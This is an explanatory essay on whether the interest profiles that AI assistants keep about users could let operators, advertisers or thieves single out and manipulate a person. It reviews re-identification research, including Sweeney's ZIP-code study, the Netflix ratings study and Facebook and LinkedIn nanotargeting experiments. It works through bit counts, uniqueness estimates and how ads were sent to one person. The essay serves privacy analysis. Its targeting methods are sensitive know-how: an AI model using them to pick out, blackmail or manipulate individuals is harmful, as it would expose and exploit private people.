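# Can an AI assistant's profile of a user's interests be used to single that user out for manipulation? What re-identification research shows

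## The argument from uniqueness to manipulation

Re-identification means linking a record without a name to the real person it describes. Researchers have studied it mostly in data that companies and public bodies thought safe to share once they had removed the names, and they keep finding that it takes very little information to tell people apart. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) examined fifteen months of mobile phone records from one and a half million people and found that four places and times were enough to distinguish 95 percent of them from everyone else. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now keep notes about their users, and a regular user's notes can easily contain more than four facts. Concluding from this that a company or a criminal could pick out any user and manipulate them takes several steps, which people often treat as one.

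### Ten notes about one user

An invented user, Nora, can illustrate who could use an assistant's profile and for what. Over a year, her assistant has noted ten things about her, but not her name. She is a 46-year-old woman who lives in Leeds, teaches chemistry at a secondary school and keeps bees. She has a teenage son with asthma, and she likes short answers. She separated from her husband in the spring, has taken out a loan that she hasn't mentioned to her sister, and doubts her own judgement about money.

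The company that runs the assistant could use it to give her better answers, the usual reason for keeping such notes, or to keep her subscribed. A lender might pay to show her an offer. If her husband opened her laptop, he would find material for the divorce. A thief could threaten to tell her sister about the loan.

Real notes look much like this. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the records ChatGPT had stored about 80 people, who had requested copies under European data protection law and then donated them. In one example, ChatGPT had recorded that the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". Companies call the feature that carries such notes into later conversations *memory*. A user's *profile* is everything an assistant has stored or inferred about them, and each recorded fact in it is an *attribute*.

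One attribute is usually not enough to identify a person. Leeds has roughly 800,000 inhabitants, so "lives in Leeds" puts Nora in a *crowd* of 800,000, where a crowd is everyone who matches a given set of attributes. "Woman" cuts it to about 400,000. Perhaps one in eighty of those is 46, which leaves 5,000. If one in a thousand of them teaches chemistry, five are left, and if only one person in several hundred keeps bees, then very probably none of the other four does. That would make Nora *unique*, the only member of her crowd. The figures for teachers and beekeepers are made up, and multiplying shares in this way treats the attributes as unrelated, which they seldom are. Chemistry teachers may well be more likely than most people to keep bees, for example. But each attribute does reduce the crowd, a rare one reduces it by a lot, and half of Nora's list is still unused.

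The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, gives a similar example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation. Many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. Whether someone stands out also depends on the group. Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, borrow an example from earlier EU guidance. A very common surname will not pick anyone out of a whole country, but it may well pick out one pupil in a classroom. Similarly, "the woman who keeps bees" would probably identify one person in Nora's staff room, but not in Leeds. So a person is unique only relative to some population and to the attributes that somebody knows. The measure called *uniqueness* is the share of people in a population whose known attributes match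 nobody else's, and the 95 percent in the phone study is one such figure.

Someone who holds Nora's ten notes can *re-identify* her by comparing them with her school's staff page and the local beekeepers' newsletter to find her surname. They don't need her name to *single her out*, which means treating her differently from everyone else, for instance by showing a loan offer to whichever user fits the notes.

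### Unique, identified, reachable

Being unique in a dataset, being identified by name and being reachable by a message often occur together, but each can occur without the other two. Much writing on privacy conflates them.

Uniqueness can be an accident. Cohen and Nissim imagine a dataset of 365 people drawn at random from the US population, and a guesser who has never seen it. The guesser picks a birthday, say March 15th. Each person matches with probability 1/365, so the probability that exactly one of them matches is

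365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 0.37.

So "born on March 15th" fits exactly one person in the dataset more than a third of the time, though the guesser has no idea who that person is or how to write to them. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) points out that if a law required that nobody could ever isolate a person in this way, even publishing nothing would break it. Cohen and Nissim therefore count a description as an attack only when it succeeds much more often than chance allows. If the guess "born on March 15th, vegan, speaks Dutch, concert pianist" fitted exactly one person even one time in ten, the guesser would almost certainly have learned something from the data. Luck can't explain the uniqueness in the phone records, but as Cohen and Nissim note, that result also came without any method for tying the traces to names.

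Suppose a witness names a burglar who has gone into hiding, and the police file otherwise describes him as a man of about thirty in a dark coat. The police have identified him by name, but his recorded attributes fit thousands of men, and they can't reach him by letter or phone.

Online advertising is the remaining case. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2016), in *Singling out people without knowing their names*, describes how an advertising network, a company that places ads on thousands of websites, stores a cookie, a small file containing a code, on a visitor's computer. When the same browser visits another site in the network, the company reads the code and chooses an ad. Its record for that code might hold a single attribute that millions of people share, such as "reads football news", and the company can still show that browser the ad. The code is unique, but it serves as an address and doesn't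 describe the person. Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that a name is only one of the identifiers a company can attach to data about a person, and that it isn't the most practical one for this kind of advertising.

European regulators use the word "identify" more broadly. For the EDPB, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. A code that an advertising company derives from someone's device is enough for that. This definition makes sense in a law meant to protect people from such treatment, but it blurs the difference between distinguishing someone and knowing their name. That difference matters a good deal for manipulation, so it helps to use "identified" only for people whose name somebody knows.

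A manipulator doesn't need to know a target's name, but does need a way to get a message to them. Nissenbaum (1999), in *The Meaning of Anonymity in an Information Age*, argued that withholding a name was no longer enough to protect people, because others could reach them through combinations of other facts. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, called what is at stake "reachability", meaning whether someone can knock on your door, call your phone or threaten you with sanctions. *Beyond the Concept of Anonymity* (2020) objects that this is too narrow. A burglar in hiding is out of reach, but hiding is a burden, and he bears it because the police know who he is. This objection seems right about anonymity in general, but it has less force against the narrower claim that manipulation needs a channel to its target.

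### The four premises

González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues (2021) make the full argument from uniqueness to manipulation in *Unique on Facebook*. They estimated how many of the interests that Facebook assigns to its users make a person unique on the platform. They also noted that, unlike phone records, these interests are available for advertisers to select when setting up a campaign. An advertiser can therefore use a set of interests that fits only one person to show an advertisement to that person alone, a practice they call *nanotargeting*. Since psychologists have found that people are easier to persuade with messages fitted to their character and motives, they conclude that nanotargeting could be a powerful tool for manipulating or blackmailing a particular individual.

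Their earliest example is harmless. In 2009 Dave Kerpen set up a Facebook ad for 31-year-old married women who worked at Likeable Media and lived in New York City. The ad told his wife, Carrie, that he loved and missed her and would soon be home from Texas, and it reached her. Kerpen targeted it without her name or email address, using only a few facts that all her colleagues would have known.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, bring the worry to conversational AI, where they think that growing personal profiles may enable exploitative influence. They are careful to add that a system's ability to infer private facts does not mean that every assistant builds such a profile. Written out for assistants, the argument has four premises:

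1. A few ordinary attributes make most people unique in a large population.
2. An assistant's profile of a regular user holds that many, accurately.
3. Whoever holds a unique profile can reach that person alone.
4. Reaching one person with knowledge of their profile makes manipulation likelier to succeed.

If all four are true, whoever holds an assistant's profile of a regular user can usually single that user out, and has a better chance of manipulating them than someone without the profile has.

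Premise 1 is about populations, and its truth doesn't depend on whether AI assistants exist. Premise 2 connects it to Nora, and the word "accurately" matters there. If she has moved to York and the note still has her in Leeds, the list may describe nobody, or it may describe another beekeeping chemistry teacher, who would receive what was meant for Nora.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook because Facebook satisfied it in Kerpen's case. Its system delivers a paying customer's message to whoever fits the customer's description. Someone who has Nora's notes but no such system must first find out who she is, and then find a way to contact her.

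In premise 4, *manipulation* means influence that exploits a person's weaknesses, usually without their noticing, instead of giving them reasons. A lender who tells Nora the interest rate gives her a reason, while one who writes to her late in the evening that her family need never find out exploits the secret and the self-doubt in her profile. The premise requires only that the second lender succeed more often than he would have without the profile, even if he usually fails.

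That premise combines two separate advantages: knowing a person's weaknesses and having that person alone as the audience. A story from British politics that González-Cabañas and colleagues retell shows the second with almost none of the first. In the 2017 election campaign, the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, wanted to spend heavily on online ads encouraging people to register to vote. His campaign chiefs thought this was a bad idea, so they spent £5,000 on Facebook ads that would reach only Corbyn, his associates and a few friendly journalists. Corbyn believed that the campaign was running as he had asked. The chiefs needed to know little about his character beyond what he wanted to see, and the trick worked because he didn't notice that hardly anyone else was getting the ads.

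The campaign chiefs didn't need premise 1 either. They used a Facebook tool that finds the accounts matching a list of contact details, such as email addresses or phone numbers, so it made no difference how many people shared Corbyn's interests. This shows that people can single someone out for manipulation without working out whether he is unique. It doesn't refute the argument, but it does mean there are other ways to single someone out, and how much a manipulator relies on uniqueness depends on who they are.

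### Operator, advertiser and outsider

Three kinds of party might use Nora's profile. The *operator* is the company that runs the assistant. An *advertiser* pays the operator to show messages to users. An *outsider* is anyone else who obtains conversations or profiles. The premises may hold for some of these parties but not others. Identification under European law also depends on the party. According to the EDPB, the same data can be anonymous in one party's hands and personal in another's, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify the person.

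The operator has Nora's account, so it can place a sentence in her next conversation no matter how many other women in Leeds teach chemistry and keep bees. Premise 1 could therefore be false and the operator's ability to target her would hardly change. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014), by Barocas and Nissenbaum, makes the general point about online companies that replace names with codes. The code may make it harder to use a person's record against them outside the company, but it doesn't limit what the company shows them or how it treats them on its own service.

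An advertiser may be in nearly the opposite position, where it has a message to deliver but cannot see the list. It can ask for people with certain attributes and let the operator's system find them. To target Nora, it would already have to know enough about her from another source. The same limit applied on Facebook. *Analysis and implementation of nanotargeting on LinkedIn based on publicly available non-PII* (2023) notes that only people with the skill to obtain or infer their target's list of interests can carry out the Facebook attack. ("Non-PII" means information that does not identify anyone by itself.) Premise 2 might therefore be true but of no use to an advertiser.

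Outsiders differ in how much they already know about a user. The EDPB's list of parties who might identify someone in a dataset includes rogue employees, partners, friends, neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies, unethical companies and cybercriminals. Nora's husband would immediately know whose notes he was reading, and he has her phone number. A thief with a million stolen profiles without names needs every step of the argument to hold, because he must find a description that fits only one person, discover who she is and work out how to write to her.

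The parties can also help each other. The EDPB gives the example of a company that could not re-identify people itself but could easily hire someone to do it, and it counts the hired skill among the company's own means. It also warns against relying on a party's lack of motive, since motives are hard to establish and change over time. A thief with no interest in Nora can still sell her notes to an interested lender.

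## How few attributes make a person unique

The first premise is that a few ordinary attributes make most people unique in a large population. Basic probability explains why this is often true, and why four facts are more than enough to single someone out in one kind of data but far too few in another.

### The arithmetic of crowds

Suppose a population has n people, and a share p of them fits some list of attributes, such as "woman, 46, teaches chemistry". Take one person who fits it. Each of the other n − 1 people also fits with probability p, so on average (n − 1)p of them share her crowd. She is unique if none of them does. If each person's attributes are a separate random draw, the chance of that is

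(1 − p)^(n − 1) ≈ e^(−np).

The approximation is very close when p is small. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) use the exact form to estimate how likely a particular person is to be unique.

| Average number of others who match | Chance of being unique |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.005% |
| 3 | 5% |
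| 1 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 99% |

The chance of being unique rises steeply as the average number of other matches falls. A single attribute that only one person in sixty has can cut that average from 3 to 0.05. Nora's city, sex, age and job match about five other people on average, so she has less than a 1 percent chance of being unique. If one person in 500 keeps bees, adding her beekeeping lowers the average to 0.01 and raises the chance to 99 percent.

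Researchers often measure identifying information in bits. One bit halves the number of people who could match, so an attribute shared by a fraction q of people carries log2(1/q) bits, and narrowing n people down to one takes log2(n) bits. That is 19.6 bits for the 800,000 people in Leeds and about 33 for everyone in the world. Being a woman gives 1 bit, being 46 gives 6.3, teaching chemistry gives 10 and keeping bees gives 9. Together they give 26.3 bits, nearly 7 more than it takes to single out one person in Leeds.

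Nora needs some of that surplus. The computer scientists Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) write in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* that 33 bits are enough to identify one person among the world's population. But in a population of n people, someone described by exactly log2(n) bits matches one other person on average, so they have only a 37 percent chance of being unique. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 4.3 more bits.

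A rare attribute adds more bits of identifying information than a common one. Knowing that Nora keeps bees adds about nine bits, as much as nine unrelated attributes that each apply to half the population. If half of all users like short answers, the note that she does adds one bit.

Related attributes narrow a crowd less than their separate frequencies suggest, because each new attribute rules out only the remaining people who lack it. A science degree would rule out many of the women in Leeds, but few of the chemistry teachers, since nearly all of them have one. Other combinations narrow a crowd more than the separate frequencies suggest. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes a Chicago ZIP code that consisted mainly of a retirement community. Most Americans are under 65, but fewer than twelve people in that ZIP code were. Sweeney therefore argues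 that the frequencies of single attributes can't in general predict how common a combination is.

### Birth date, sex and ZIP code

The best-known number in this field comes from Sweeney's study, which used the 1990 US census to estimate that 87 percent of Americans, 216 million out of 248 million, likely had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. The figure was 53 percent using town instead of ZIP code, and 18 percent using county. The ZIP code combination mattered because many hospital datasets included all three facts but left out names. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave the same three facts with names, and in 1997 she used it to find the medical records of the state's governor, William Weld.

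The 87 percent comes from a rough method of counting. The census tables Sweeney used gave the number of people in each age group in each ZIP code, but not their birthdays, so she compared the size of each group with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For people aged 19 to 24, there are 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, she counted all of them as likely to be unique, and if it had more, she counted none.

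By the formula above, if 4,380 people were scattered at random over 4,380 combinations, only 37 percent of them would be unique, but the rule would count them all as unique. The rule can also undercount. One ZIP code that Sweeney mentions, the home of a state university in New York, had 4,666 residents in this age group. Her method counted none of them as unique, though about a third probably were.

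*Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) used better data. The 2000 census gave the number of men and women of each exact age in each ZIP code, and Golle assumed that births fall evenly across the year. He found that 63 percent of Americans were unique, and 61 percent when he applied his method to 1990 data. He lacked details of Sweeney's analysis, so he couldn't explain the gap between their results for certain, but he suspected that the 1990 figures by ZIP code were too coarse. Sweeney's all-or-nothing counting probably explains much of the gap too.

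A simple calculation in American Scientist (2014) happens to match Sweeney's figure. It assumes 5,000 people of one sex in every ZIP code, with birth dates drawn at random from 36,500 possibilities, which makes 87 percent of them unique. Real populations are less evenly distributed, and people in large age groups or crowded districts are harder to tell apart. Golle's method accounts for this, so 63 percent is the better figure to use.

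Golle also measured how much the result depends on the detail of each fact:

| Sex and... | With ZIP code | With county |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full birth date | 63.3% | 14.8% |
| Birth month and year, without the day | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Birth year alone | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The day and month carry most of the identifying information in a date of birth, about 8.5 bits. Someone who knew a person's age but not their birthday, as in Nora's notes, would hardly ever find a unique match. For Americans under 50, the median group with the same sex, ZIP code and year of birth had 200 people. Some were much larger. A 21-year-old man at Camp Pendleton, a military base in California, shared all three attributes with 4,099 others.

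Adding attributes quickly raises the chance that a person is unique. Rocher and colleagues re-examined the Weld case with a statistical model that learns from a sample how common each attribute is and how attributes go together. The model estimated a 58 percent chance that Weld's combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth was unique. Sweeney's match had a higher chance of being correct, 77 percent, because even if two people shared those attributes, picking one of them would be right half the time. If the hospital records had also shown that Weld had five children, the match would have had a 99.8 percent chance of being correct.

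The same model is the source of the often-repeated claim that 15 demographic attributes are enough to re-identify 99.98 percent of Americans. Rocher and colleagues computed the figure for Massachusetts, but the rest of the country is probably not very different. Fifteen attributes, even fairly common ones, can easily carry more than the roughly 28 bits needed to single out one person among 300 million. Date of birth, area of residence, marital status and sex distinguished 78.7 percent of 3 million people in a direct count of the study's census data.

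### Films, phones and credit cards

A census records the same few facts about everyone. By contrast, a record of films, places or purchases has thousands of possible entries, and each person has only a small fraction of them. Researchers call such data *sparse*. Two people picked at random will have few entries in common, and most people have at least a few rare ones.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that a few film ratings can identify a person's record in a dataset without names. Netflix, then a film rental company, had published the ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names so that outsiders could compete to improve its recommendations. The attacker was assumed to know a handful of films a subscriber had rated, and roughly when. A program scored every record by how well it fitted these facts, and accepted the best match only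 if the scores justified it. Schneier (2007), a security writer, reports in *Why "Anonymous" Data Sometimes Isn't* that the program could pick out 99 percent of the records from eight ratings, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were up to two weeks out. He adds that rare films matter so much because, outside the hundred most popular, people's viewing habits are "all pretty individual".

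The method's tolerance for errors matters for profiles, which may contain wrong or outdated notes. An exact-match search fails if one fact is wrong, but a score can still identify the person if the other facts provide enough bits of information.

The phone study by de Montjoye and colleagues used hourly records of which antenna a phone was near. Four places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of people, even though none of the four has to be unusual. Distinguishing one person among 1.5 million with 95 percent confidence takes about 25 bits of information. Four unrelated points provide that much if each matches about one person in 75, and the share of people near a given antenna at a given hour is usually far smaller. Because a person's movements are related, real points together provide less information than their separate shares suggest.

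De Montjoye and colleagues blurred the data by merging neighbouring areas and lengthening the time periods, and found that uniqueness fell only slowly, roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. If that relation held exactly, making the data ten times coarser would leave uniqueness at about four-fifths of its original level.

The figures differ between places. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, a study of phone records from Shenzhen, China, found that four points made nearly 75 percent of people unique, and that more points raised this only to about 80 percent. Shenzhen had many users who seldom made calls, and people who leave few traces are harder to tell apart. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant for a recipe once a month may never give it enough information to make their profile unique.

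The results for credit card records are similar to those for phone records. *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"* (de Montjoye and Pentland, 2016) defends a study of three months of purchases by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The shop and day of four purchases were enough to distinguish 90 percent of the card holders. The researchers then made the records much less precise by grouping shops into clusters of 350, grouping dates into fifteen-day periods, and giving only rough prices. Four purchases now distinguished fewer than 15 percent of people, but ten distinguished more than 80 percent. A longer list of vague facts can therefore distinguish people about as well as a short list of exact ones.

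### Unique in the data, unique in the country

A person who is the only match in a dataset may still share the same attributes with someone outside it. Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015) raised this objection to the card study in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, a short version of which appeared in the journal *Science*. The 1.1 million card holders were probably only part of their country's population, so a purchase history that was unique among them might also fit someone who banked elsewhere. An attacker could then easily pick the wrong person.

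If a combination of attributes fits one person in a million, the formula gives someone who has it a 90 percent chance of being unique in a sample of 100,000. But in a country of 60 million, 60 other people would match on average. So for short lists of demographic facts, uniqueness in a small sample is weak evidence of uniqueness in the whole country.

Rocher and colleagues replied to this objection by estimating the chance that a match in a sample is also the only one in the population. They tested the method on populations for which they had everyone's records, so they could check the estimates. When the model, trained on only 1 percent of the people, gave someone more than a 95 percent chance of being unique, it was correct about 93 percent of the time. An attacker who finds one match in a partial dataset can therefore often tell whether to trust it.

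The dispute over location data was about how fast uniqueness falls as more people join the dataset. Khaled El Emam, a specialist in anonymising health data, had estimated that four location points would make only about 1 percent of people unique in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested his method on three months of phone records from a million people. Two points made 86 percent of people unique in a sample of 200,000. From that figure, El Emam's method predicted that 30 percent would be unique in the full million, but about 70 percent were. His calculation in effect assumed that everyone who wasn't unique matched exactly one other person, which produces the lowest estimate the data allow.

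Farzanehfar and colleagues modeled uniqueness from when people use their phones, how often they do so and how they divide their time between places. They estimated that four points would make 93 percent of people unique in a dataset of 60 million, which extrapolates to a population sixty times larger than the one they observed. They also calculated a minimum that doesn't depend on the details of the model. Uniqueness falls more slowly as a dataset grows, so extending the decline seen near one million people in a straight line must underestimate uniqueness in larger datasets. For 60 million people, this method gives a minimum of 22 percent with four points and 87 percent with five. The four-point minimum is a weak guarantee, but the five-point minimum is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large enough dataset hides the individuals in it.

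### Facts an attacker would need

Sánchez and colleagues also doubted that an attacker could learn the necessary facts. The card study assumed that the attacker already knew where and when a person had made several small purchases, and sometimes roughly what they had paid. Such details are rarely public. A neighbour is much more likely to know someone's age, sex and address, and which hospital they stayed in.

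This is a good objection to reading the 90 percent as the share of card holders a stranger could identify. It applies differently to an assistant's profile, because whoever holds the profile already has the attributes. To identify Nora, a thief who has her notes but not her name would still need a second source that contains her name and enough of the same facts.

Sánchez and colleagues point out that even complete uniqueness doesn't supply that source. Uniqueness therefore sets an upper limit on how many people anyone could identify *with certainty* from a given set of facts, and the number identified in practice can be far lower. Narayanan and Shmatikov tried their method on the public film ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database users. According to an editor's note in KDnuggets (2007), a data-mining newsletter, they found a strong match for just two, both of whom had unusual ratings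 of less popular films. Many of the others may not have been in the Netflix data at all, since it covered only an eighth of subscribers, but the match rate is still far below 99 percent.

The published dispute over the card study was mostly about a separate question, whether data owners can blur records enough to release them safely. Sánchez and colleagues argued that proper anonymisation could protect the nearly four million California hospital discharge records they worked with. The usual approach, *k-anonymity*, makes facts vaguer or removes them until every person shares a description with at least k − 1 others. De Montjoye and Pentland replied that the hospital data was a textbook example that bore no resemblance to modern data with very many attributes, where they said such methods fail.

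Both sides have a point about their own kind of data. The hospital file had nine attributes that an outsider might know, few enough for a data owner to coarsen. Purchase records have thousands of possible entries, and the card study's own blurring stopped working once an attacker knew ten purchases. The question of safe release mostly doesn't arise for an assistant. Its operator keeps the notes to give Nora better answers, and a note that she works "in education, in northern England" would be less useful for that than the original.

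### Accuracy in larger populations

*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives the most general account of how group size affects identification. Its formula uses tests in smaller groups to predict a technique's *correctness* in a large one. Correctness is the average share of people whom the technique matches to the right record. A unique person counts as one, and each of four people with the same attributes counts as a quarter, because a guess among them would be right one time in four.

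The formula has two parameters: the average number of bits that the known facts carry, and what Rocher and colleagues call tail complexity, which describes how much of the population has rare combinations of facts. It includes both because an average can hide large differences between people. Suppose the known facts carried 60 bits for half the world's population and 20 for the other half. The average would be 40, well above 33, but everyone in the second half would share their facts with about 7,000 others. The extra bits about people who are already unique don't help identify anyone else. In the formula, an average of 40 bits can mean that a technique correctly identifies 99 percent of the world's population or only 45 percent, depending on the tail complexity.

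Rocher and colleagues checked the formula against 476 curves from experiments with demographic records, phone apps, shopping, location traces, faces and written texts. When they used it to predict the result for a group ten times larger than the one they had tested, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for demographic records and about 10 for machine-learning methods such as face recognition. The formula predicts that a technique that is right 99 percent of the time among 100 people and 80 percent among 1,000 would be right only about 21 percent of the time among 10,000.

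Some kinds of information identify people in large populations much better than others. One face recognition system would correctly identify an estimated 62 percent of the world's 7.5 billion people from a single photograph. Simple technical details of web browsers would identify 75 percent of 4 billion devices. But the accuracy of recognising authors by their writing style fell quickly once there were more than 100 to 1,000 candidates, which matters for anyone trying to match conversations to people. *Expanding the attack surface* found that a program that learned people's habits from location and grocery records lost accuracy only slowly as the dataset grew.

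Premise 1 is therefore well supported for detailed records of where people go and what they buy, even across a whole country. For ordinary personal facts, it depends on which facts are known and how many. Age, sex and city are far from enough, a full birth date and postcode are enough for a majority of Americans, and a dozen or so facts are probably enough for nearly everyone. Averages are likely to be misleading for assistants' profiles because the profiles vary so much. One user's notes may include a rare hobby, while another's list only a common job and a preference for short answers.

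Rocher and colleagues warn that low average accuracy doesn't make data safe, because a re-identification technique that is right about only 5 percent of people still exposes that 5 percent. A thief with a million stolen profiles could focus on users with an unusual job or hobby.

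## Interests as identifying attributes: the Facebook and LinkedIn experiments

An assistant's notes on Nora record that she keeps bees and teaches chemistry, which is not much like phone location records or card purchases. The closest thing researchers have measured is the list of interests that Facebook assigns to each user, such as "Italian food". Facebook infers these from what people do on its own service and on other websites where it is present. González-Cabañas and colleagues estimated how many interests it takes to make someone unique among 1.5 billion people, then tested the estimate by trying to send ads only to themselves.

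### Estimating N_P

Their measure, *N_P*, is the number of interests that makes a person unique with probability *P*. If *N_P* is 12 when *P* is 50 percent, knowing 12 interests of each user is enough to single out half of them.

Only Facebook could look up which of its users share which interests, but its advertising system showed any advertiser how many people matched a given combination. The researchers therefore needed only real users' lists of interests to test. They had 2,390 lists from people who had installed a browser extension that estimates how much Facebook earns by showing them ads. The median list had 426 interests, the longest had 8,950, and all the lists together contained about 99,000 different interests.

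For each user, the researchers drew one interest at random and asked how many people in the fifty countries with the most Facebook users had it. They then added a second interest from the same user's list and asked how many people had both, and so on up to 25, the most that Facebook allowed. This gave them more than 2,200 crowd sizes for each number of interests. Half of the users had a crowd no larger than the median of these sizes, and nine in ten had one no larger than the 90th percentile.

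The difficulty was that Facebook never reported a crowd smaller than 20. In January 2017, when the researchers collected their data, a crowd of 20 and a crowd of one looked the same to an advertiser. They therefore fitted a line to the sizes they could see and extended it below 20:

log V = −A log(N + 1) + B

Here N is the number of interests, V is the median (or other percentile) of the crowd sizes, and A and B are constants chosen to fit the data. The logarithm of one is zero, so the line reaches a crowd of one person when

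N_P = 10^(B/A) − 1.

The researchers did this for interests drawn at random and again for each user's rarest interests:

| Chance of being unique | Rarest interests needed | Random interests needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.7 | 11.4 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 17.3 |
| 90% | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 27.0 |

About four of a person's rarest interests, or 22 random ones, will single them out nine times in ten. An attacker with a complete list can pick out the rarest interests, but one with only scraps of information is closer to the random case. González-Cabañas and colleagues thought that few attackers would see a complete Facebook list. A thief with all of Nora's notes could pick out the rarest details, and would start with the note about bees and ignore the one about short answers.

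Narrowing 1.5 billion people down to one takes 30.5 bits, and narrowing 20 people down to one takes 4.3, so the researchers could observe roughly the first 26 bits and had to extrapolate the rest by extending the line. The extension is fairly short, but it covers the range where people become unique. The published margins of error are narrow (21.7 to 22.7 interests for the 90 percent figure), but they account only for the chance of having sampled different users, so they would be just as narrow if the true curve bent away from the line below 20 people.

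The users were also self-selected. About 82 percent were men, most were between 20 and 39, and all had wanted to know what they were worth to Facebook. Self-selection matters less here than in an ordinary survey, because the crowd sizes came from Facebook's whole user base and only the lists of interests came from the volunteers. But if people who install such a tool have more unusual interests than most, the real N_P is higher.

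### Popular and overlapping interests

A simple calculation suggests that far fewer than 12 random interests should be enough. The median interest among the 99,000 belonged to 418,530 people, or about one in 3,600. If three such interests were unrelated, the average number of other people who had all three would be about

1,500,000,000 × (418,530 / 1,500,000,000)^3 ≈ 0.03,

which makes someone unique about 97 percent of the time. In the data, it took about 12 random interests to make even half of the users unique. The likely reasons are that people's lists are full of popular interests and that interests overlap, though both explanations are inferences from the published figures.

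The median audience of 418,530 gives every interest in the catalogue equal weight. But an interest with 40 million people appears on a hundred times as many lists as one with 400,000, so an interest picked at random from someone's list is much more likely to be a popular one. Some of the interests had audiences in the hundreds of millions. If 11.4 unrelated interests narrowed 1.5 billion people to one, each would on average cut the group to about a sixth of its size, which is the effect of an interest shared by about 235 million people.

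Popularity is probably only part of the explanation. Someone interested in beekeeping is more likely than most people to be interested in honey and gardening too, so adding those interests to the combination rules out few people. Accounts with very long interest lists have a similar effect. An account with 8,950 interests matches a great many combinations, and such accounts probably make up a growing share of the remaining matches as more interests are added.

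The shape of the fitted line is evidence that interests overlap. If interests were unrelated, each new random one would typically shrink the crowd by the same factor. But the data for random interests fit a line in log(N + 1) almost perfectly, which means each new interest shrinks the crowd by a smaller factor than the last. On a line that ran from 1.5 billion people with no interests specified to one person with 11.4, the first interest would shrink the crowd more than 300-fold, and the twelfth would only halve it.

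An assistant's notes probably overlap in the same way, so three notes about unrelated parts of someone's life could narrow down who they are more than ten notes about one hobby.

### Twenty-one ads for three people

In October and November 2020, three of the researchers ran an experiment with themselves as the targets. For each target, they picked 22 random interests from the list Facebook had assigned to that person and set up an ad for people who had all 22. They then removed interests to make ads with 20, 18, 12, 9, 7 and 5. The ads could go to any of Facebook's 2.8 billion users, and each ran for 33 hours.

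An ad counted as a success only if it reached the target and nobody else. Facebook had to report that the ad had reached one person, and the target had to click through to a web page made for that ad alone. The target also had to save Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing the ad, which showed the interests the advertiser had chosen.

The table shows how many people each ad reached. An asterisk means that the target was not one of them.

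| Random interests used | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 9,824* | 89,328* | 39,520* |
| 7 | 2,992* | 1,843 | 2,221* |
| 9 | 743 | 1,152 | 749 |
| 12 | 152 | 201 | 1 |
| 18 | 1 | 92 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine of the 21 ads reached only their target, including eight of the nine that used 18 or more interests. The model's predicted success rates for the 21 ads add up to between ten and eleven successes, so the extended line was reasonably accurate in the range where nobody could check it directly.

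The experiment tested only three people, though. All were consenting researchers who study advertising, so they may not be typical users. All seven ads for each person also drew on the same set of 22 interests, so one very rare interest could have helped several of the ads succeed. The experiment shows that nanotargeting worked on Facebook in 2020, but it is weak evidence of how often it would have worked on other people.

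The nine successful ads cost €0.12 in total, and Facebook charged nothing for three of them. Each ad that used five interests cost about €29 because it went to thousands of people. Advertisers pay for each showing, so smaller audiences cost less to reach, and the price does not deter someone who wants to target a single person.

The successful ads, however, ran for between 44 minutes and 32 hours before the target first saw them, so someone who wanted to reach Nora on the evening after a quarrel could not have counted on doing so.

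### Skills on LinkedIn

The three targets on Facebook supplied their own lists of interests, which a stranger could not have looked up because Facebook doesn't publish them. *Analysis and implementation of nanotargeting on LinkedIn based on publicly available non-PII*, by a team that included three of the same researchers, repeated the experiment using the location and professional skills listed on a person's profile, which anyone with a LinkedIn account could read.

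The team collected 3,352 profiles that listed at least one skill, and asked LinkedIn's advertising system how many of its 970 million users matched various combinations. They estimated how many skills it takes, together with a location, to make someone unique:

| Chance of being unique | Location and rarest skills | Location and random skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3 | 8 |
| 75% | 5 | 13 |
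| 90% | 14 | 21 |

Without location, reaching 75 percent takes about 29 random skills instead of 13, and most users don't list that many. The Facebook experiment used only interests, and González-Cabañas and colleagues expected that adding facts such as town, workplace or number of children would have reduced the number of interests needed. Nora's notes include both interests and facts of this kind.

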